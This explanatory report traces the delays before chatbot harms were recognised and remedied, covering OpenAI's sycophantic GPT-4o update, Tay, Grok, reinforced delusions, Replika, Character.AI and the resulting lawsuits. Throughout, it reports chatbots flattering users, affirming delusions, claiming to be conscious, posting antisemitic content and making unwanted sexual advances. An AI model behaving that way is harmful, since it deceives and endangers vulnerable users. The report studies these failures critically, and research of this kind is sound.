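OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It would let volunteers try some new versions before release, announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In training, it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction than to their immediate reactions. It planned to let users choose among several personalities.

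Blocking a launch on a tester's judgement is the change most relevant to April, when OpenAI knew of testers' doubts but had no rule requiring it to act on them. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because a company doesn't have to disclose that a tester's doubts stopped an update, and has a reason not to disclose that it ignored them. At the end of July 2025, the Georgetown brief reported that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

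OpenAI's promise of a sycophancy evaluation is easier to confirm. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, included sycophancy scores. The company collected the model's replies to conversations resembling real ones and graded each reply for flattery. It also used such grades as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore measuring sycophancy and training against it within about fifteen weeks of HH.

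### What was left after the rollback

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, known inside OpenAI as GG. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o available, dates OpenAI's statement about this version to 27 March 2025. GG was already flattering. When Altman called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" on the weekend of the update, he blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

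Early checks by outsiders were limited. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supported this in the literal sense. This one answer showed little about how ChatGPT would respond to other questions. On 8 May, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked more broadly in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the restored version was any better.

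In OpenAI's figures from August, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the corresponding GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still quite sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI published no score for HH, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the flattery the rollback removed and how much came back with GG.

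*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or home-made science. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply for eight behaviours, including praise, escalation and treating a delusional premise as true. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of the harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by strength. GPT-5 was only slightly better at the helpful behaviours, such as pushing back, and still flattered the user.

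The ratio is less exact than it looks because a simulated user may not behave like a real one, the two human graders agreed only moderately, and there were just 14 opening prompts. GPT-4o also behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, the channel that software developers use, as it did in the ChatGPT interface, and one API version reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. Measurements of "GPT-4o" therefore depend on when and where they were taken, and none of these figures can represent GG's behaviour on the day after the rollback.

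Repeating the test is no longer simple, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and that month also removed the API version meant to match it.

Going back several updates might not have produced a candid model either. In May 2025, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of eight models from several developers, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice. On average, the models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of replies, against 22 per cent for people answering the same questions, and accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent, against 60. The paper also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the top-voted comment said they had, the models still sided with the poster in 42 per cent of cases. Human advice on Reddit can be harsh, so a higher rate of sympathy is not in itself a fault.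 Still, the results suggest that HH was an extreme case of a common tendency. OpenAI had removed HH by 29 April, but the model it kept in service had a milder form of the same hazard.

### Tay and Grok

The same times can be measured for two other chatbots that misbehaved in public. Microsoft designed Tay, its Twitter bot of March 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who address it on X (formerly Twitter). The table measures Grok's times from the code change that xAI later blamed for the misbehaviour.

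| | GPT-4o update | Tay | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 24 April 2025 | 23 March 2016 | 7 July 2025, about 11 pm Pacific time |
| First recognition | Within 2 days | Within hours | The next morning |
| First public acknowledgement | Within 2 days | 1 day | Within 19 hours |
| First remedy | 3 days | Less than a day | 16 hours |
| Full explanation or apology | 8 days | 2 days | 5 days |

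Tay began making racist remarks within hours of its launch. The next morning, Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that the bot had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known female game developer. By then Microsoft was saying it was working on the problem. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. On 25 March, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and wrote that it had filtered and stress-tested the bot and run user studies on it, but had overlooked this particular attack.

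Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. On 30 March, a week after the launch, it accidentally put the bot back online during a test, and Tay posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Nothing suggests that the second episode was as ugly as the first, but Microsoft had not yet met its condition when Tay returned. Drawing on a release that had lasted less than a day, the company had also written in its apology that AI developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". Seven years later, OpenAI made a close version of this argument for releasing in steps.

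How long it took to recognise Grok's harms depends on which update is blamed. By xAI's account, a change to the code that feeds posts to the bot on X went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025 and brought back a set of outdated instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI noticed undesirable replies the following morning and disabled the bot on X after the change had been live for 16 hours. That afternoon, Grok's account posted that xAI was aware of the posts and was removing them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) carried the statement about 19 hours after the code change. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that users could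 still talk to Grok privately while its public account was frozen.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that his team had improved Grok "significantly". By Sunday, the technology site Gizmodo was reporting strange replies from Grok, including one that repeated the trope of Jewish control of Hollywood, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. A month earlier, Grok had called claims of Jewish control of the media antisemitic. xAI changed the system prompt several times between Sunday and Tuesday, according to eWeek. On Tuesday morning, before xAI had acknowledged a problem, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that the new instructions told Grok to assume that some media sources were biased.

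Counting from Musk's announcement, the first press report came after two days and the remedy after four. Gizmodo described one of the replies on 6 July, so the code change of 7 July cannot have caused it. The change may have made the behaviour much worse, but xAI's figure of 16 hours covers only the last and most extreme part of the episode. In its first statement, xAI credited the millions of users on X with helping it to identify problems quickly. Users had identified this one by Sunday, but the company did not act on it until Tuesday.

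Musk and xAI also disagreed about the cause. In its apology on Saturday 12 July, xAI wrote that the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model". According to Maginative, Musk posted the same day that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through the system prompt and had failed because there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model (the trained network). If he was right, deleting the code removed a trigger but left the tendency in place, much as OpenAI's rollback had done with GPT-4o. Four days after the 16-hour incident ended, Musk was still looking for a remedy, which he expected to come with xAI's next foundation model.

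## Reinforced delusions, recognised over many months

A single screenshot was enough to expose Grok's praise of Hitler or ChatGPT's flattery, but another kind of harm to ChatGPT users cannot be seen in any one reply. Over days or weeks of conversation, some users became convinced that they had made a great discovery, that the chatbot was conscious or that the world was a simulation, and the chatbot agreed with them.

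Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, in which delusions may come with hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Mania brings grandiose ideas, high energy and little need for sleep. A chatbot reinforces delusions when it affirms or elaborates on a user's false, fixed beliefs as they talk.

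The press called these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has yet established that the chatbot is the cause. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, argue that even the word "psychosis" overstates the symptoms. Most known cases centre on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and lack hallucinations and disordered thought.

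### How a conversation feeds a delusion

A model computes each reply from the text in its context window, which is the most text it can process at once. The first ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens (fragments of words), or about 3,000 words, so the beginning of a long conversation soon dropped out. GPT-4o's window was 128,000 tokens, or about 94,000 words. ChatGPT's memory feature later allowed replies to draw on conversations from weeks or months earlier.

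A model is also more likely to treat an idea as true if the conversation has already done so. Typically, a user begins with ordinary tasks and moves on to personal or philosophical questions. The user then suggests something unusual, and the model agrees and adds a detail. The model bases its next reply partly on that agreement, while the user takes it as confirmation from an outside source. Nicholls and colleagues describe the user and the chatbot as influencing each other, with family, friends and doctors coming to seem less credible than the chatbot.

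*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbots for mental health risk, describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. The date of the first harm is therefore unknown in most cases.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use such systems. Futurism dates his prediction to August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The exchanges seem real, and few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. This was a hypothesis, and Østergaard had no cases to support it.

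He soon began to hear of some. Users, and especially their relatives, have written to him since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The university does not say how many of these messages came in the first year or what they described. Because the messages were private, they also did little to inform OpenAI.

OpenAI had another kind of warning from its own research. In the autumn of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so the result does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. The research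 also did not look for delusions.

In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this put the behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and material involving the sexual exploitation of children. They did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common such exchanges were.

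Rolling back the April update did not remove the problem, because it restored the flattering version from March. That spring Rolling Stone described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reportedly reinforced, and on 13 June The New York Times published a long investigation. One of its subjects was Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant who first used ChatGPT for office work, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025). The chatbot later told him that he was living in a simulated reality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users experienced psychotic episodes after following harmful advice from the chatbot* reported that OpenAI, in response, acknowledged that earlier updates had made the chatbot more likely to agree with users and said it was studying the emotional effects.

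By August, posts about "AI psychosis" were spreading on social media, and mental health experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the anecdotes warranted study (*What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*, 2025). That month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Users who missed GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI also began routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which partly protected people who had gone back to GPT-4o.

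On 27 October OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious mental distress. A month later Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The total is a minimum, because the reporters could count only the cases that reached them, and it covers several kinds of crisis, including suicidal ones. It cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

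OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, the company said that newer models now offered the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). It did not mention delusions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the remaining users at about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily ChatGPT users. Developers could still use other versions of GPT-4o through the API.

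### How far the starting point moves the lag

The recognition period could reasonably start with the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 or with the launch of GPT-4o, the model most often linked with these cases, on 13 May 2024.

| Stop event | Date | Months after ChatGPT's launch | Months after GPT-4o's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Østergaard publishes his hypothesis | August 2023 | 9 | −9 |
| Emails reach OpenAI's leaders | March 2025 | 28 | 10 |
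| The New York Times investigation; OpenAI acknowledges more agreeable updates | 13 June 2025 | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | August 2025 | 32 | 15 |
| OpenAI publishes its estimates | 27 October 2025 | 35 | 17 |
| The New York Times counts nearly 50 crises | Late November 2025 | 36 | 18 |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 38 | 21 |

Counting from the later launch instead of the earlier one reduces every lag by 530 days, which is a much larger share of the lag for the early events than for the late ones. The lag to the March emails shrinks by almost two-thirds, and the lag to the removal of GPT-4o by less than half. Across all the events, the lag ranges from minus nine months to more than three years.

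The argument for dating the harm from GPT-4o is that a conversation could not have stayed on one theme for weeks without its long context window. Nicholls and colleagues also report that such delusions were rarely described until about a year after its launch. The letters to Østergaard are the main evidence for an earlier start. If even one of those written in 2023 described a real delusion, the harm predates GPT-4o.

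The delay could also be measured from a later date, when the updates of early 2025 made the chatbot more flattering. OpenAI released GG, the version it restored after the April rollback, on 27 March, and The New York Times published its investigation 78 days later. But GG is unlikely to have prompted most of the March emails, which had probably arrived by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame a series of updates that year, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which one, if any, is the right starting point.

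About 15 months passed between GPT-4o's launch and the arrival of GPT-5. Onset time and reporting delay together account for the first ten, ending with the March emails. The acceptance delay, up to OpenAI's public statement in June, was about three months, and the remedy delay was about two. If Kwon's remark is counted as the acknowledgement instead, acceptance came in March and the remedy delay was five months. Either way, most of the time had passed before OpenAI's leaders are known to have heard of the problem. The company shares the blame for those ten months too, because it was not looking for distress in the conversations it held.

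The date when the lag ends is as uncertain as the date when it begins. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 as following its guidelines in 27 per cent of cases and the October version in 92 per cent. OpenAI chose conversations likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but the gap suggests that the August change was only a partial remedy. In September, Nicholls and colleagues easily got the early GPT-5 to support a delusion. Ending the lag in October rather than August adds two months, and ending it with the removal of GPT-4o adds about six.

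### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of sign. At the time ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which turns the percentages into numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
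| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The weekly figures also cannot be summed into a yearly total, because the same person may appear in more than one week.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation, and had outside mental health experts review them. After the release of GPT-5, its safety team applied the guides to a statistical sample of real conversations. GPT-4o was no longer the default model by then, so the figures cannot show how common the signs were in the spring, when the emails arrived. OpenAI called its work an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might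 change materially as its methods improved.

Signs as rare as these are hard to count. OpenAI explained that it had to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else will flag 400 real cases and about 300 false ones, and miss 100 real cases. The measured rate will be 0.07 per cent instead of the true 0.05, and three in every seven people flagged will have shown no such signs. Because false alarms raise the count and missed cases lower it, the published figure could be too high or too low.

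Even a true sign is not a diagnosis. A psychiatrist would ask how long a belief had lasted, whether the person could doubt it, whether drugs or lack of sleep might explain it, and how the person was managing at home and at work. A transcript may contain none of this information, and a user who claims to be receiving signals from a satellite may be writing a story. The sign also doesn't establish the cause, since a person who is already ill may tell ChatGPT about symptoms it did not help produce.

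The figure of 560,000 people covers possible signs in one week, most of which may have led to no crisis, while The New York Times count of nearly 50 covers crises that reporters learned about over many months.

OpenAI's comparison of its models is stronger evidence, because clinicians rated actual replies. In 677 difficult conversations about mental health, they found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. However, OpenAI commissioned the ratings and selected the conversations, and two experts rating the same reply agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

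### Patients and chat logs

Before 2026 almost all the evidence came from the press and online forums. Østergaard's group then searched for cases in the records of roughly 54,000 patients at a large Danish psychiatric service. Their study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, appeared in a psychiatric journal in February 2026.

The researchers searched the clinical notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". They found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two members of the team read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions, which they found in 11 patients.

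Clinicians who knew the patients wrote the records, and the search covered a whole service, not only cases that reached a newspaper. But clinicians were not required to ask about chatbots, so the count of 38 patients cannot be used to estimate the rate of harm. All the patients were already in psychiatric care, so the records don't show what happens to people who were well. Some patients' delusions grew worse while they were using ChatGPT, but the records don't establish that ChatGPT was the cause.

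The number of notes mentioning harmful use rose clearly over time, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Harm may have become more common, more patients may have used chatbots, or more clinicians may have recorded the harm. Østergaard concluded that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though he acknowledged that knowledge is still limited. His advice that clinicians ask patients about chatbots is easier to defend, because asking takes little effort and would improve the records.

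Individual case reports give the detail that records lack. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who talked to a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, and this idea became a large part of his manic beliefs. He also slept badly, but did not hallucinate. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the primary cause, because drugs had set off the episode. They could read what the chatbot had written, which was seldom possible in earlier reports. A single case cannot show how often chatbots reinforce delusions.

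In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected conversations on a much larger scale. Through a survey and a support organisation called the Human Line Project, they obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message for 28 features, such as a user's delusional statement or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 messages by hand.

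Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of theirs, and in 21.2 per cent they claimed or implied that they were sentient. About half the users had developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as they did after other messages. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

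Unlike OpenAI's percentages or hospital records, these logs show what happened in some of the worst cases, including how the chatbots responded. The evidence is limited, though, because the participants had come forward believing chatbots had harmed them, and the researchers had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Messages of affection may lengthen a conversation, or deeply involved people may both write more and declare their love. GPT-4o's high share does not show that it was more dangerous than its rivals, because it was the default model in the world's most used chatbot.

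The labels are uncertain. The language model agreed with the human majority on 77.9 per cent of the checked messages. Two researchers reread every message it had labelled as a violent thought and confirmed only 82 of 133. They confirmed 69 of the 81 it had labelled as suicidal. OpenAI's figures may contain similar errors, because they also depend on recognising rare statements in a vast number of conversations.

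### One conversation put to five models

Researchers cannot tell from logs whether another chatbot would have replied differently to the same person. To find out, Nicholls and colleagues, psychologists and psychiatrists mainly at the City University of New York and King's College London, gave five models the same conversation history. The history came from September 2025, when one of the researchers wrote to the early GPT-5 as "Lee", a fictional man who was depressed and withdrawn. Over 116 turns Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took a name, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence.

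The team then gave each model new messages from Lee, such as a proposal to stop his medication or to cut himself off from his family. Each model answered 12 of these messages three times: with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Four more messages made sense only with the full history. Raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored 195 of the 200 replies. They scored four harmful behaviours, including accepting the delusion as true and adding to it, and four protective ones, including challenging it and suggesting outside help, each from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present).

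| Model | Released | Mean risk score | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The length of the history mattered most for GPT-4o, whose risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. At first it denied having emotions or consciousness, but with the full history it claimed to be "an emergent mind". When Lee asked whether he might be unwell, it assured him that the glitches he had noticed were real. GPT-5.2 became safer, with its safety score rising from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns, because it treated what Lee had already said as evidence that he needed help.

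The researchers tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024, before the updates that made it more flattering. The hazard was therefore present on the day of release, at least in long conversations, about ten months before the emails reached Altman. This is the best evidence for measuring the delay from GPT-4o's launch. It does not show that the original version harmed anyone, and the hazard may have caused harm less often before the later updates.

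Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were released in November 2025, five months after The New York Times had made the problem widely known, and scored no better than a model from 2024. One developer had already recognised the fault, but this evidently did not lead xAI and Google to fix it in their own models. The better (lower) scores of Claude and GPT-5.2 show that xAI and Google could have done better.

The comparison has weaknesses. Lee was a fictional user, the models continued a conversation that another model had written, and the team collected only one reply to each message. When they repeated two of the tests five times each, the replies were largely consistent. They also used the API with no system prompt, and the ChatGPT app may behave differently, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

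*DelusionEval* (2026) is less encouraging about the newest models. It tested models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and harm, and found that newer models were not reliably safer. With 350 earlier messages added to a history, models failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 showed far less delusional behaviour than Grok 4.20, but every family of models showed it at a substantial rate. Real histories are a more realistic test than Lee's, but these come from a few severe cases, and the people in them were not responding to the models under test.

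### Do chatbots cause the delusions?

A chatbot might cause a delusion in somebody who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen one that was already forming, or just be what a person who is falling ill happens to talk to. Researchers disagree about how far each explanation holds, and much of the literature still consists of argument. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six conceptual and one that tested models.

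Coincidence must explain some of the cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many people will be using it when they become ill. The scoping review notes that people in the early stages of a first psychosis often look up their strange experiences on a search engine, and a chatbot can now take its place. Delusions have also long featured new technology. As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients feared radios, satellites and implanted chips.

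A radio, however, does not reply to its listener. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that chatbots differ because they converse, show signs of empathy and reinforce what the user believes. The chat logs partly support him, since the chatbots in them endorsed and enlarged the delusions as well as featuring in them. But a person may hold a delusion just as firmly when nobody agrees with it, so a chatbot's agreement does not prove that it deepened the belief.

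The view that chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability has the broadest support. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, proposed that a user's vulnerability and pattern of use interact with a model's sycophancy and false statements. This would explain why most heavy users stay well and why the Danish notes describe patients whose delusions worsened. The mechanism is provisional, and *The Parallel Consultation* holds that present evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or aggravate psychosis.

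The evidence that chatbots can make a healthy person delusional is weaker. Some of the documented cases involve people with no psychiatric history, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that a disproportionate number of the cases are first episodes of psychosis. Chatbots making healthy people ill would explain this, but an illness may also develop unnoticed for some time before a first episode. Families may also be quicker to blame a chatbot when the patient had always seemed well, which would increase the share of first episodes among the reported cases.

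Reports of reinforced delusions multiplied after OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, which suggests but does not prove that the updates did harm. Reports also multiplied after newspapers began to write about the subject, and Nicholls and colleagues say it is unclear whether the cases increased or only the attention to them.

Better evidence would establish whether a patient's first symptoms came before or after heavy chatbot use began, or compare heavy users with similar people who do not use chatbots. The change of default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 offered another test. If GPT-4o had been making users ill, signs of psychosis should have become less frequent once most users had switched, allowing for any general trend. OpenAI holds the conversations from both periods, but its published estimates cover only the later one.

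## Companion chatbots, self-harm and the lawsuits

Many of the people whose delusions a chatbot reinforced survived and could describe what happened. When a user dies, relatives often discover the conversations only afterwards, and the public may first hear of them when the family sues. Most of the dates for the gravest harms linked to chatbots therefore come from lawsuits. The earliest of these suits concerned companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or character for an ongoing relationship. Users had publicly complained about such products long before any family sued.

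### Replika's reviews and Italy's order

The San Francisco company Luka opened Replika to the public in November 2017. Users name a companion, choose its appearance and chat with it, often every day. Luka later sold a subscription that let users make the companion a romantic partner. Some wanted this, but others complained that their Replika made sexual advances they had not invited, or continued after they told it to stop.

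Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University in Philadelphia looked for such complaints among 35,105 negative reviews on the Google Play store and found 800, or about 2.3 per cent. This figure cannot be converted into a share of users, because most people never write a review. The complaints were public and dated, and Luka could have read them. The researchers published their count only in 2025.

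Vice had already reported in January 2023 that users felt sexually harassed by Luka's chatbot. On 2 February Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, the lack of any real age check, and app store comments in which users had flagged sexual content.

The Italian order came about 63 months after Replika's launch. The lag for the sexual messages is at most that long, because Luka changed the product several times and outsiders cannot tell which change caused them. The order came only three weeks after the Vice report. The Italian authority could order a stop before investigating, without having to persuade a court.

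Luka removed erotic role play that same month, though the timing does not prove that the order was the reason. Some users who had wanted the feature grieved for companions that now seemed cold, and moderators of a users' forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The first remedy, removing the feature, came within weeks of the press report but distressed a different group of users.

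In 2025, more than seven years after the launch, the authority fined Luka five million euros for breaches of data protection law. The finding did not address whether any conversation had injured anybody.

### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them written by other users. It opened to the public in September 2022, two and a half months before ChatGPT. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to one of the characters. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued both the company and Google that October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning law group, says Google supported the product's development.

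| Date | Event | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public | 0 |
| 28 February 2024 | Setzer dies | 17 |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues; the company announces new safeguards | 25 |
| May 2025 | A judge lets the main claims proceed | 32 |
| 25 November 2025 | The company ends open-ended chats for under-18s | 38 |
| January 2026 | Press reports a settlement | 40 |

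The onset time is 17 months, and the reporting delay, from the death to the suit, is 237 days. On the day of the suit, Character.AI expressed sorrow and listed safeguards, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a prevention line, but it did not accept that its chatbot had contributed to the death. The acceptance delay is therefore zero if promising safeguards counts as an acknowledgement, but it never ended if only an admission counts. The remedy delay is zero to the first safeguards and 399 days to the end of open-ended chats for minors, a step that went much further and came after several more families had sued.

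In one of those later suits, filed in September 2025, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, sued Character.AI over her death in November 2023. She had died nearly four months before Setzer, but her case reached court eleven months after his. Until then, Setzer's was the earliest death in a suit against the company, and the onset time appeared to be 17 months. If the allegation by Peralta's parents is right, it was 14 months.

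### The families who sued OpenAI

Some users came to treat ChatGPT as a companion, though it was not sold as one. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used it at first for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents then found the conversations on his phone, and they sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days after his death. They alleged in their complaint that the chatbot had drawn him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place", whereas a trusted person might have sent him to a professional (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

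On the same day, OpenAI published a post on the safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company planned to refine how it blocked content and make emergency services easier to reach, and it conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Parental controls followed at the end of September. Counted from the launch of GPT-4o, the onset time was eleven months, the reporting delay four and a half months, the acceptance delay nil and the remedy delay about one month. But OpenAI had acknowledged only a hazard, the weakness in its safeguards, and has contested the claim that the chatbot caused this death.

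On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project jointly filed seven suits. Four concerned people who had died between June and August. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists them as Lacey, 17; Shamblin, 23; Enneking, 26; and Ceccanti, 48. In the other three suits, living plaintiffs alleged psychological harm. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the lawyers said that people had started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork, recipes or work, and that it had gradually become a manipulative confidant.

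Other suits concern people who never used the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 11 December. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and himself in early August, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped turn them against her. In April 2026 seven families sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and 30 more people sued in September.

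In the table, the lag runs from the death or attack to the first suit.

| Case | Date of the harm | First suit | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta (Character.AI) | November 2023 | September 2025 | About 22 months |
| Setzer (Character.AI) | 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 237 days |
| Raine | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking, Ceccanti | June to August 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 3 to 5 months |
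| Madison | June 2025 | June 2026 | About a year |
| Adams | Early August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | About 4 months |
| Tumbler Ridge | 10 February 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 78 days |
| Wan | 12 February 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 257 days |
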